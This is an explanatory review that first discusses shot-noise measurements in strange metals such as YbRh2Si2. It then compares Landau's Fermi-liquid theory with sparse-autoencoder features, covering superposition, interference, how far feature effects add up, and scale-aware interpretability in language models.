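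*Comment on "Shot noise in a strange metal"* (2023) also attributes the measured noise to phonons, and separately argues that quasiparticles survive in YbRh₂Si₂. In ordinary metals the same quasiparticles carry heat and charge, which fixes the ratio between the two conductivities. This rule, the Wiedemann–Franz law, holds in YbRh₂Si₂, which the comment cites as evidence. Chen and colleagues accept that crystals of the material show no large departure from the law at these temperatures. They use the law in their thermal model of the wire, where it leads to a Fano factor of √3/4 and makes the measured noise look more anomalous.

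Later work has made low noise harder to interpret. *The role of electron interactions in a failed insulator* (2025) discusses a similar suppression of noise in wires of another metal, a form of tantalum. The paper argues that if the electrons exchange energy fast enough to share a common temperature, the noise is a measure of only that temperature, not of what the charge carriers are. Anything that cools the electrons would then lower the noise, with or without quasiparticles.

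Patri and colleagues calculated the shot noise expected if electrons split into holons and spinons. The two contributions combine like the noise of two resistors in series, each weighted by the square of its share of the total resistance. At the transitions they studied, the holons dominate both the resistance and the noise. In a strong electric field, the predicted noise is far below the Fermi-liquid value in long wires but above it in short enough ones. They describe a general theory of shot noise near such critical points as an open problem.

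The 2026 noise measurements on YbAl₃, a metal with coherent heavy quasiparticles, suggested that its electrons lose significant energy to phonons. A heavy-fermion metal can therefore have quasiparticles and still show the effect that Polyak and colleagues propose for YbRh₂Si₂. Chen and colleagues want to extend their measurements below 3 kelvin, where phonons would normally matter less. But in YbAl₃ the energy loss grew as the temperature fell, so measuring at lower temperatures may not rule phonons out.

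## What carries over from the physics to a neural network

Landau's formula gives the energy of a liquid as a sum over quasiparticles plus a sum over pairs of them. Researchers can write a network's behaviour in the same form, with features in place of quasiparticles. But most of the reasons the formula works in a liquid have no counterpart in a network, so researchers have to test whether it works there.

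### The response as a series

Ma and colleagues choose one input, one layer, and K of the features active there. They also choose a number g that measures some behaviour, such as the model's score for one answer minus its score for another. To get a baseline, they remove the contributions of all K features and leave the rest of the activation unchanged, including the SAE's error. They then put back different subsets of the features, run the rest of the network for each subset, and record g.

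Let sᵢ be 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The response is then

g = g₀ + Σ aᵢsᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ cᵢⱼₖsᵢsⱼsₖ + …

where the sums run over single features, pairs, triples and so on. Here g₀ is the response at the baseline, aᵢ is the effect of adding feature i alone, and bᵢⱼ is the extra effect of having i and j together. If one feature raises g by 2, another raises it by 3, and the two together raise it by 6, then their pair term is 1. Values of sᵢ between 0 and 1 describe a feature at part of its normal strength, though its effect may then not follow a straight line.

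Landau's formula for δE has the same structure, with the occupation change δn in place of s, the quasiparticle energy ε in place of a, and f/V in place of b.

The full series for g has a term for every subset of the K features, so it fits the responses of any network exactly. It is informative only if the later terms are small enough to drop. In the additive regime, g₀ and the single-feature terms predict the response well. In the pairwise regime, a good prediction also needs the pair terms. In the strongly interacting regime, a large part of the response remains unexplained even with the pair terms. The SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) of Ma and colleagues is the fraction of the variation in g that a model of a given order leaves unexplained. The boundaries between regimes depend on how much error a user can accept. The same network can also be in different regimes for different behaviours,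 inputs or dictionaries.

### Why the series has to stop early

A network can have a large pair term and still fit the quasiparticle picture. In helium-3 the pair interaction is very strong, but Landau's theory still works because the terms for triples of quasiparticles become small near the Fermi surface.

A model that stops at low-order terms can be fitted with far fewer measurements. Ma and colleagues use 16 features per input in their main experiments, which gives 65,536 possible subsets. An additive model has 17 coefficients and a pairwise model has 137, so either can predict tens of thousands of unmeasured responses. If terms of every order matter, the model needs 65,536 coefficients, and fitting it requires measuring the response to every subset.

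Roberts (2021), in *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, makes the same argument about physical theories in general. If any group of N units can interact, there are about 2^N possible interactions, and measuring their strengths takes about as many experiments as anyone could ever do on the system. If at most k units interact at once, the number of possible interactions falls to roughly N^k/k!. Roberts adds that such a theory is simple only in a particular set of variables. A series that doesn't settle may therefore mean the researcher chose the wrong features. For example, electrons are poor units for a one-dimensional liquid, but the liquid has other, long-lived excitations.

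Even a pairwise description is harder to use in a network than in a liquid. In a liquid, a few Landau parameters describe the interactions between all pairs of quasiparticles near the Fermi surface. A dictionary of 131,072 features has about 8.6 billion pairs, and no known symmetry relates one pair to another. Researchers can measure interactions only between features that occur together on the inputs they study.

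The terms also shrink differently in the two cases. Near the Fermi surface, the energy of a single quasiparticle goes to zero, which is why Landau's first two terms are of the same order. In a network, halving every feature's contribution roughly halves the single-feature terms, divides the pair terms by four and divides the triple terms by eight. Any smooth network is therefore close to additive for small enough changes, whatever features the researcher chose. Consistent with this, Ma and colleagues found that the departure from additivity fell in eight of nine settings when they removed only half of each contribution. A test of independence has to use changes as large as the ones researchers make when they ablate or steer.

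### Correspondences

Other parts of Landau's theory have rough counterparts in a network. The pairings below are inferences from how the two constructions work, and none is an established equivalence.

| In a Fermi liquid | In a network | How good the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Pair interaction f | Pair terms in the response | Good in form, but no symmetry relates different pairs |
| Few excitations at low temperature | Few active features on each input | Partial: fewer interactions, but not weaker ones |
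| Long lifetime | Persistence across layers | Partial: a feature may change because the network is using it |
| Residue Z | Explained share of an activation | Weak: a small Z is harmless, but a large SAE error may not be |
| One-to-one match with the free gas | Same features in repeated SAE runs | Weak: two SAEs can agree without matching the network |

Cooling a liquid reduces the number of excitations, which improves Landau's description. Raising the penalty λ makes an SAE's features sparser, but it changes only the description, not the network's activation. Whatever the remaining features no longer cover moves into the error term. Sparsity does reduce the number of pairs that can interact, from 1,225 with 50 active features to 45 with 10, but any of the remaining pairs may still interact strongly.

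A quasiparticle's lifetime and a feature's persistence both concern whether something lasts long enough to be useful. A quasiparticle has to last long enough to have a well-defined energy, while a feature only has to survive until the final layer that uses it. Decay makes the quasiparticle description less accurate, but a feature that turns into something else at the next layer may be part of the network's computation. For example, a layer that combines "capital city" and "France" into "Paris" has done something useful even if neither original feature survives.

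The comparison with the residue, Z, is the most misleading of these. A Fermi liquid can have good quasiparticles even when Z is tiny, but an SAE's error passes into the next layer and can affect the output. A small error doesn't guarantee good features either, because two SAEs can reconstruct an activation equally well with different features.

In Landau's theory, each low-energy state of the liquid corresponds to one state of the gas, and the density of particles fixes the size of the Fermi sea. Nothing similar fixes the number of features, since researchers can train dictionaries of very different sizes on the same layer. Finding the same feature in two training runs is evidence that it does not depend on the random starting weights. But both runs use the same training objective, which could produce the same error in both.

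### What is missing

**A neural network has no ground state.** Landau measures every excitation from the liquid's ground state, its state of lowest energy. In a network, researchers have to choose a baseline, and the choice can change the result. The neuron described earlier outputs 0.9 when two features are present and zero when either is missing. If both features start absent, adding either one alone does nothing, so neither seems to matter by itself, and the whole response is a pair term of 0.9. If both start present, removing either one lowers the output by 0.9, so each seems essential.

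Ma and colleagues deal with part of this problem by averaging each effect over the presence and absence of the other selected features. For the neuron above, this gives each feature an average effect of 0.45. But the rest of the activation still comes from one particular input, so the measured effects and interactions can differ for another input.

Because a neural network has no energy function, the coefficients of g describe only one behaviour, and each new behaviour needs its own set. Landau's parameters, by contrast, all describe one energy, so physicists can fit them to some measurements and check them against others. The network also has no equivalent of the threshold at F₀ = −1, so no particular size of pair term marks the point where the description fails.

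In a Fermi liquid, the exclusion principle leaves quasiparticles near the Fermi surface with very few ways to decay, even when the interaction is strong. Neural networks have no such rule to limit how two features affect the same later neuron. Training may happen to produce weak interactions between features, but researchers have to check this separately for each layer and behaviour.

Landau's argument starts with a gas of non-interacting particles and follows its labelled states as the interaction slowly increases. Training also changes a network gradually, but it starts from random weights, not from the final features with their interactions switched off. There are therefore no labels to follow from start to finish, so researchers cannot use Landau's argument to show that a list of features is complete.

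Quasiparticles result from the liquid's own dynamics, and experimenters can see them as peaks in photoemission. An SAE's directions come instead from an outside objective, minimizing reconstruction error and total feature strength, neither of which measures what later layers do. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the finest detail a network has learned from the finest detail a tool tries to resolve. The size of an SAE's dictionary helps set the detail it tries to resolve, but nothing ensures that this matches what the network has learned.

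The apparent independence of features could therefore come from the sparse autoencoder (SAE) used to find them. Ma and colleagues found some evidence against this. They compared SAE directions with random rotations of the same selected contributions, which span the same space and have the same total, and the SAE directions were closer to additive in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The SAE objective seems to favour directions that interact less, although random rotations are an easy standard to beat.

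### The infinite-width limit

A network with infinitely many neurons in each layer is the closest neural network equivalent of a free system. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021) uses it as the starting point for a theory of real networks. Before training, the weights are random, and each neuron adds up random contributions from every neuron in the layer below. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this sum approaches a Gaussian (a bell curve) as the number of contributions grows. In the infinite limit, all the statistics of the network's output follow from one table of covariances, which shows how the outputs for different inputs vary together. Physicists call a Gaussian theory of this kind free because its units do not interact.

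For a network with n neurons per layer, Roberts and Yaida add corrections in powers of 1/n. According to Roberts, the 1/n correction introduces interactions among four neurons at a time, and the 1/n² correction introduces interactions among six. These corrections build up from layer to layer, so their size depends on the ratio of depth to width. For a network with 50 layers of 5,000 neurons, the ratio is 0.01.

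When L/n is zero, the neurons do not interact. When it is small, the first correction is enough to describe the network accurately. When it is large, the neurons are strongly coupled, and networks with different random weights vary so much that no simple description covers them. Residual connections, which give a transformer its residual stream, allow a larger ratio before the neurons become strongly coupled.

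The three cases resemble the additive, pairwise and strongly interacting regimes, but they describe neurons rather than features. In the theory, neurons are statistically independent when, across many networks with random weights, the value of one doesn't help predict the value of another. Independence of features concerns the effects of particular directions inside one trained network. A wide network could have nearly independent neurons at the start of training and strongly interacting features at the end.

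In the free limit, the network also learns no features. Each weight changes so little during training that the hidden layers barely change, although the small changes together are enough to alter the output. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) call this the lazy regime in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

Networks can still learn features in some infinite-width limits. Simon and colleagues describe one in which the final layer's weights shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. The weights then have to move further to produce the same output, so the hidden layers change and groups of neurons specialize in different aspects of the data. In Roberts and Yaida's theory, feature learning comes in with the same 1/n corrections as the interactions between neurons, so removing the interactions also removes the learned features. This differs from Landau's case, where he could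 start with free particles and then add the forces.

Bondesan and Welling (2021) use the language of particles more literally. In *The Hintons in your Neural Network*, they describe particle-like excitations, which they call Hintons, in a quantum neural network designed for optical quantum computers. Hintons have no direct connection to the features that an SAE finds.

### Scale-aware interpretability

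The nearest existing proposal to a physics of features is scale-aware interpretability, a research agenda from Greenspan and colleagues. It uses renormalization, which replaces a detailed description with a coarser one, adjusted to keep the large-scale behaviour the same. A researcher would choose a behaviour to preserve and an amount of error to allow. A tool would then merge or discard fine features, rank the rest by their importance for that behaviour, and give a limit on how much the discarded detail could change it.

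Larger SAEs often split features into finer ones. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a "scientist" feature that splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The coarse feature may be enough for studying whether the model writes about science, but the distinction between the three people matters for studying whether it gives the right date of birth.

The main requirement is separation of scales, meaning that once the coarse features are fixed, changes to the fine details should alter the chosen behaviour by no more than a known amount. This differs from independence in Landau's sense because the coarse features may still interact strongly with one another.

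In another way, the requirement is stricter than a good additive or pairwise fit, because the aim is a guarantee that also covers rare and potentially catastrophic cases. SAR is an average over subsets of features, so it can be low even if a few combinations behave very differently from the prediction. Greenspan and colleagues suggest checking for separation of scales by disturbing the directions that should not matter and measuring the effect. This test can reveal a violation, but it cannot prove the guarantee unless it covers every possible disturbance.

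Greenspan and colleagues expect renormalization to be a useful analogy for neural networks, but they do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics, and they are unsure which methods will transfer. A network may need many features even in its coarsest useful description, and guarantees proved for simple models may weaken in real ones. They also list ways the approach could fail, such as merging features in the wrong order or discarding a "dangerously irrelevant" feature, which becomes small in the coarser description but still has a large effect on behaviour. They call for a toy model and a general-purpose tool, and leave both to future work.

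An earlier blog post, *Renormalization Redux*, set out some of the same ideas. A field theorist objected that it had not named a regulator, the rule for removing the part of a theory that causes trouble. Physicists often ignore momenta above some limit, which is justified when their theory is only meant for low energies. The field theorist asked what the equivalent rule would be for a network, and what would justify it. The authors replied that the ratio of depth to width was one candidate and a scale set by the data was another, but that nobody had worked out how the two fit together. A similar problem arises with SAEs, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary without a theory of how large it should be.

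Another reader argued that nothing inside a network shows which details matter. For example, a model may go off topic and then return. A user might not care about the detour, but a method designed to preserve every predicted word would still have to explain it. Greenspan and colleagues later avoided part of this problem by having the researcher choose which behaviour to preserve. This makes the task well defined, but a guarantee about one behaviour does not cover harms that the researcher did not think to measure.

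A third objection was that the approach may treat networks as more uniform than they are. The reader asked whether methods from physics could identify a tiger's cells and tissues from chemical measurements taken at every point inside it. The authors said they did not want to assume uniformity, and compared a network to a metal with impurities. Physicists can model the few nearest impurities individually and treat the distant ones as background noise. Similarly, the authors hope to model a few specific circuits individually and use a simple statistical description for everything else. They also said that real AI systems as a whole are not close to the Gaussian limit, because a Gaussian model captures no patterns in the data except correlations.

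## Overlap between feature directions and the role of sparsity

The harm caused by interference from superposition depends on how many features are active at once and on whether those features tend to occur together.

### The toy model

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to compress n artificial features into m dimensions and then recover them. Each feature xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network gives each feature a direction wᵢ and adds up the contributions:

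h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + … + xₙwₙ

It then estimates each feature by projecting h onto that feature's own direction:

x̂ᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ)

Training adjusts the directions and the biases bᵢ to minimize the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which the researchers set in advance.

In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active on most inputs, the network represented only the two most important ones, in perpendicular directions. With sparser features, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. With still sparser features, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

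The reason for the change is easiest to see with two features and one dimension. The network can store one feature and ignore the other, or store both in opposite directions, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂. Shi and colleagues compare the average squared error of the two options for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active independently with probability p. Ignoring one feature gives an error of p. Storing both gives 2p², because both readings are wrong when both features are active, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs. For p = 0.1 the two errors are 0.1 and 0.02, and storing both is better whenever p is below one half. This advantage depends on the ReLU, since a linear read-out of h explains at most half of the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

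In a larger model with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, training arranged the feature directions into opposite pairs, triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and square antiprisms. Many of these groups lay at right angles to one another, so a feature interfered only with others in its own group. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such regular shapes are partly peculiar to the toy model.

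The effect of sparsity is easy to reproduce. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained similar networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. The networks dropped most features when each was active on at least 30% of inputs, but represented all 100 with negligible interference when each was active on 2% or fewer.

### The pentagon

Suppose five features are represented by unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart. Each vector overlaps its two neighbours by cos 72° = 0.309 and the other two vectors by cos 144° = −0.809. The squares of all these overlaps, counting each pair twice, add up to 7.5. According to Shi and colleagues, no arrangement of five unit vectors in a plane has a smaller total.

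If only A is active, at strength 1, projecting onto the five directions gives 1 for A, 0.309 for B and E, and −0.809 for C and D. The ReLU removes the negative values. A bias of −0.309 removes the false signals on B and E, but it also lowers A's reading to 0.691. Trained networks compensate by making the directions longer. Lengthening all five by about 20% and using a bias of −0.447 brings A's reading back to 1, but the reading for a feature at strength 0.5 is then only 0.28.

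The table gives the final readings for directions of length 1 and a bias of −0.309.

| Active features, each at strength 1 | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B and E | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A is inactive and both its neighbours, B and E, are active, each adds 0.309 to A's reading. The bias cancels only one of these contributions, so A still reads 0.309. B and E overlap each other by −0.809, which reduces both of their readings to zero. The network therefore detects A, which is inactive, and misses B and E. A better read-out would not help, because the activation is the same as when A alone is active at strength 0.618. When only A and B are active, however, their overlap cancels the bias and both readings are correct.

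If each of five features is independently active on 1% of inputs, only about 2% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. This rises to 10% when each feature is active on 5% of inputs, and to 84% when each is active on half of them. The same five directions can therefore represent features that are nearly independent when inputs are sparse but almost unreadable when inputs are dense.

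Overlapping features interact only because the ReLU breaks additivity. Before the bias and the ReLU, each reading is a plain sum, so B adds 0.309 to A's reading whatever else is active. After both steps, B alone adds nothing to A's reading, and neither does E alone, but together they add 0.309, which is a pair term in the sense used earlier.

### Many features in many dimensions

The activation vectors of language models have thousands of dimensions, which leaves room for many directions that are almost perpendicular. Suppose k features are active at strength 1 and all feature directions are random unit vectors in d dimensions. If a researcher reads some other feature i by projecting the activation onto its direction vᵢ, the error is the sum of the overlaps vᵢ · vⱼ over the k active features j.

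To estimate its size, rotate the axes so that vᵢ lies along the first one. The overlap vᵢ · vⱼ is then the first coordinate of vⱼ. The squares of the d coordinates of vⱼ add up to 1, and no axis is special, so the first coordinate has an average square of 1/d. Positive and negative overlaps are equally likely, so the products of different overlaps average to zero when the sum is squared. Only the k squares are left, giving a mean squared error of k/d and a typical error of

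√(k/d)

The residual stream of Google's small language model Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. The typical error in a feature's reading is about 0.15 when 50 features are active and about 0.47 when 500 are. An active feature has a reading of about 1, so it stands out clearly from the error in the first case but much less clearly in the second.

Even an error of 0.15 leads to some mistakes, because there are so many inactive features. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve and a researcher counts any reading above 0.5 as active. Of 16,384 features, about 6 inactive ones would be wrongly counted as active when 50 features are active, and about 2,200 when 500 are active.

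Sparse features can be compared to particles in a dilute gas. Each particle collides with others at a rate proportional to the density, so the total rate of pair collisions is proportional to the density squared, and three-particle collisions are rarer still. At low density the particles are nearly free, even if they repel each other strongly on contact. Elhage and colleagues similarly split the toy model's loss by how many features are active on an input. As features become rarer, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate.

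This comparison works well for the pentagon, where each feature can interfere with only a few others and is rarely active at the same time as they are. It works less well for random directions, because every active feature overlaps slightly with every other, as if the particles exerted a weak long-range force on each other. Cutting the number of active features tenfold reduces the typical error only by a factor of about 3.2.

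The estimate assumes that all active features have the same strength. If they don't, the sum of their squared strengths replaces k, so one feature of strength 10 causes as much error as 100 features of strength 1. The estimate also assumes that features are read out by simple projection, and a more sophisticated method might be more accurate. Most importantly, it assumes that the directions are random and unrelated to which features are active together.

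Unusual combinations of active features can cause much more interference than average. A typical overlap in 2,304 dimensions is 1/48, so if 50 active features all overlapped a target feature with the same sign, they would shift its reading by about 1, as much as the target feature itself does. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear read-out that works for every combination of k features needs a width that grows nearly as k². Methods that instead search for the sparsest explanation of each activation need a width roughly proportional to k.

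An attacker could exploit these combinations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) points out that crafted inputs can activate features that never occur together in natural data. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to small malicious changes to the input more than tripled as superposition formed. Interference probably doesn't fully explain this vulnerability, though, because Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that training networks to resist attacks sometimes increased superposition.

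Errors can also build up from layer to layer, so some of the theoretical constructions described in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) put an error-correction layer after each computation layer.

### Overlap in trained language models

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured overlap in the output layers of open language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Each output layer has one vector for each token in the vocabulary, and they treated these vectors as feature directions. After they scaled the vectors to length 1, the average squared overlap was roughly 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, as it would be for random directions. When there are many more vectors than dimensions, no arrangement can have an average much below 1/d, so the average overlap in these models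 is close to the lowest possible.

The average squared overlap can be close to 1/d even when some features form clusters of related directions. Llama 3 8B has 4,096 dimensions and more than 128,000 tokens. If its token vectors were random, the squared overlaps of one vector with all the others would add up to about 31. A hundred related tokens whose vectors each overlapped that one by 0.3 would add 9 to this total, raising the average by less than a third. That increase would be hard to see in a rough trend across models of very different widths. Output tokens also differ from the features inside a network, so the result is only indirect evidence about SAE features.

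*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that related features in language models overlap because the overlap lets them share information. For example, what a network learns about one feature can carry over to similar ones. On this view, language models do not keep important features as close to perpendicular as possible.

### Correlated features

Elhage and colleagues had already found that correlations change how a toy network arranges its features. When features usually occurred together, the network made them perpendicular if it had room, placed them close together if it had less, and merged them into one direction if it had less still. It tended to put features that never occurred together in opposite directions. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that this does little harm because the network only has to distinguish which of the two is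 present and never has to read both at once.

Overlap can also make a reading more accurate. Suppose two features almost always occur together, and the network stores both in one dimension with a weight of 0.707, so that h = 0.707(f₁ + f₂). Multiplying h by 0.707 gives the reading for either feature:

0.5f₁ + 0.5f₂

When both features are active at strength 1, both readings are correct, but half of each comes from the other feature. When only one is active, both readings are 0.5 regardless of which one it is, so the readings can't be used to identify it.

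Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, tested whether this happens with the correlations in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out very common words such as prepositions. For each block of 20 lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of the words appeared. They trained the toy network to compress and recover about 1.6 million of these records. The true features were known because each was the presence of a word.

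The directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order. This matched how often the months appeared together in the text, where January occurred more often with December and February than with August. No two months had perpendicular directions, yet a decoder without a ReLU explained 98% of the variance in which months were present. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December", which helped the network recover "Christmas". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled, so they did not create a false signal.

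The word "Beatles" was too rare to get a nearly separate direction. The network could hardly recover it when it was the only word present, but explained more than half of its variance in real passages. In 81% of the test samples containing "Beatles", the other words helped the network recover it more accurately. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal for "Beatles".

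This works because many words vary together. If all the variation in the records came from m independent patterns, an m-dimensional network could recover every word exactly with a linear decoder. Real text only approximates this, so the ReLU has to remove some of the remaining error. With 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a recovery test with a linear decoder, and another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear decoder.

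The arrangement also depends on how many dimensions the network has. In a simpler experiment with twelve features correlated in a circle, the network reproduced the circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged the features in opposite pairs, and with twelve, each feature had its own dimension. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, favored constructive use of overlap, because recovering features from shared patterns needs smaller weights than giving each feature a strong direction and filtering out the interference.

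Helpful interference still makes features depend on each other. If the reading of "Beatles" relies partly on a band member's surname, ablating the surname will weaken that reading. Steering with the "Beatles" direction alone may also have less effect than the word has in a normal passage, because the supporting words are missing.

Correlations also undermine the √(k/d) estimate. Overlaps from related features tend to have the same sign, so their sum grows in proportion to the number of active features rather than its square root. Ten active features that each overlap a target by 0.1 shift the target's reading by 1, about seven times the typical error from 50 random features.

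The network in these experiments is much simpler than a language model. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters of related words and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words it had already seen, not to predict the next one. They have no full theory of when a network will use interference and when it will filter it out. Words clustered by topic even when the network recovered them poorly, so a sensible arrangement does not prove that the representation is accurate.

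### How many features are active

The estimate also depends on k, the number of active features. SAE researchers usually report L0, the average number of latents active on each token, but this number depends heavily on how they train the SAE. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) notes that the true features of a real language model are unknown, and argues that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns the wrong features. An L0 of 50 therefore does not directly measure how many features the network is using.

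Counts over a whole prompt are much larger. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used an SAE with about 16,000 latents at each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, for a total of 425,984 latents. About 10,700 to 31,100 of them changed between a prompt and an altered version of it, or roughly 400 to 1,200 per layer. These counts cover whole prompts, so they are not estimates of k for a single token.

Bereska and colleagues measure how many features a layer uses across a whole dataset. They calculate each latent's share p of the total activation, and from these shares an effective number of features:

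F = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Four latents with equal shares count as 4 features, while three with shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ count as about 2.8. Dividing this count, F, by the number of neurons gives a measure of superposition, which is 2.5 for five equally used features in two neurons. In the small language model Pythia-70M, this ratio peaked in the early MLP layers and then fell. The ratio does not measure how many features are active at once, and it depends on the SAE.

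### Features that are active on many inputs

Some latents are active so often that sparsity does little to prevent them from being active at the same time as others. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents in Gemma 2 2B that are active on more than 10% of tokens. Their figures imply about 100 such latents near the end of the network, so on average more than ten are active on any token.

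Sun and colleagues found evidence that these dense latents reflect signals in the network itself, rather than being created by SAE training as researchers had suspected. They removed the part of the activation space that the dense latents covered and trained a new SAE on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space covered by an equal number of sparser latents, the new SAE still learned many dense ones.

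Most of the densest latents came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE latent cannot have a negative strength, so it takes two to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. Counting both as features would overstate how many the network has. In the toy model, by contrast, an opposite pair is two separate features that share a dimension.

Some dense latents track information useful on almost every token, such as the position in a sentence or paragraph. Others affect how certain the model's prediction is, or favour next words that begin with a particular letter. A network could limit interference from such features by keeping other feature directions further from theirs. In the toy model, when Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon more frequent, the other directions moved away from it. The SAE experiment shows that dense signals occupy a limited part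 of the activation space, but not that other features lie outside that part.

The meaning of a dense latent can also depend on the text. One pair of dense latents in a middle layer seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model with pairs like this one and used another language model to judge which latent's example passages each output resembled. For the pairs that steered best, its judgment was uncertain in about 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts.

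These dense latents may mark whichever topic is current, in which case no fixed label would describe them. They could also have a general meaning that is hard to recognize. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser features.

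## Whether the effects of several features add up

Features with perpendicular directions are easier to read, but their effects on behaviour do not necessarily add up. Ma and colleagues measured how close the effects of SAE features come to adding up in several language models. Other groups have combined steering vectors, which is usually a rougher test. Across these studies, the effects range from almost perfectly additive to barely additive, depending on the layer, the strength of the intervention and the behaviour.

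### The keep-or-remove experiment

Ma and colleagues ran their main experiments on Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B. For each prompt, they selected the 16 strongest SAE features at one layer and one token, then used the procedure described earlier to measure the response with some kept and the others removed. They left the rest of the activation unchanged, so keeping all 16 features gave exactly the original activation. Rebuilding the activation from the kept features alone would not have reproduced the model's normal behaviour, even with all 16 kept.

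They tested six behaviours: repeating a name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a gendered pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying the indirect object of a sentence, and comparing numbers. For most of these, the response g was the model's score for the correct next token minus its score for an alternative. For each prompt, they drew 384 random subsets of the features, keeping each feature with a 50% chance. They fitted a formula for g to 256 of the subsets and tested it on the other 128.

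They calculated the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR) as

SAR = (average squared error of the best formula) / (variance of g over the subsets)

The first-order SAR uses the additive formula, and the second-order SAR uses the pairwise one. A value of 0 means the formula fits perfectly, and a value of 1 means it does no better than predicting the average response.

### A two-feature example

Suppose the response is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either one alone, and 3 with both. Summing their separate effects predicts a response of 2 with both, so the interaction accounts for a third of the actual response. Yet the first-order SAR is only about 5%.

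The SAR is so low because the best formula does not use the effects measured from the empty baseline. Adding one feature raises the response by 1 if the other is absent and by 2 if the other is present. The fitted effect is the average of these, 1.5, and the best additive formula is

g ≈ −0.25 + 1.5s₁ + 1.5s₂

where s is 1 for a feature that is present and 0 for one that is absent. The formula gives −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75, so every prediction is off by 0.25. The average squared error is 0.0625 and the variance of the four responses is 1.1875, which gives a SAR of 5.3%.

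Adding the separate effects of 1 predicts the response exactly for three of the subsets and is off by 1 for the fourth. The average squared error is 0.25, or 21% of the variance. The effects also don't add up when measured from the full activation. Ablating either feature alone lowers the response from 3 to 1, so adding the two ablation effects predicts a total drop of 4, but the actual drop is 3.

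The same calculation for other simple cases gives a sense of scale.

| Neither | First only | Second only | Both | First-order SAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100% |

A behaviour that needs both features has a SAR of only 33%, even though neither feature does anything alone. The SAR is also 33% when either feature is enough to produce the behaviour. One-at-a-time ablation can therefore fail completely even when the SAR is only 33%.

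### Splitting the residual into interactions

Ma and colleagues prove that the SAR is exactly the share of the variance that comes from interactions above a chosen order. For a pair of features i and j, the interaction is

Δᵢⱼ = g(both) − g(i only) − g(j only) + g(neither)

with the other 14 features held in some fixed combination, called the background. The interaction can change with the background, so the proof uses its average over all backgrounds. For a larger group B, Δ_B is a similar alternating sum over all the subsets of B. When every feature has an independent 50% chance of being present,

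SARᵣ = (1/V) Σ (1/4)^|B| (average of Δ_B)²

where V is the variance of g, |B| is the number of features in B, and the sum runs over all groups with more than r features. In the two-feature example, each feature contributes 1.5²/4 = 0.5625 to the variance, and the pair contributes 1²/16 = 0.0625. These add up to 1.1875.

Averaging over backgrounds can shift an interaction from one order to another. If two features reinforce each other when a third is present, and oppose each other equally strongly when it is absent, their average pair interaction is zero, and the effect counts as an interaction among three features instead.

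Adding up the effects of ordinary ablations can also give a large error even when the SAR is low. Suppose all 16 features have the same average effect a, every pair has the same interaction b, and there are no interactions among larger groups. A first-order SAR of 5% then corresponds to b ≈ 0.17a. Each feature interacts with 15 others, so ablating one feature with all the others present lowers the response by a + 7.5b, or about 2.3a. The 16 separate ablations add up to about 36a, while removing all 16 features at once lowers the response by only 16a.

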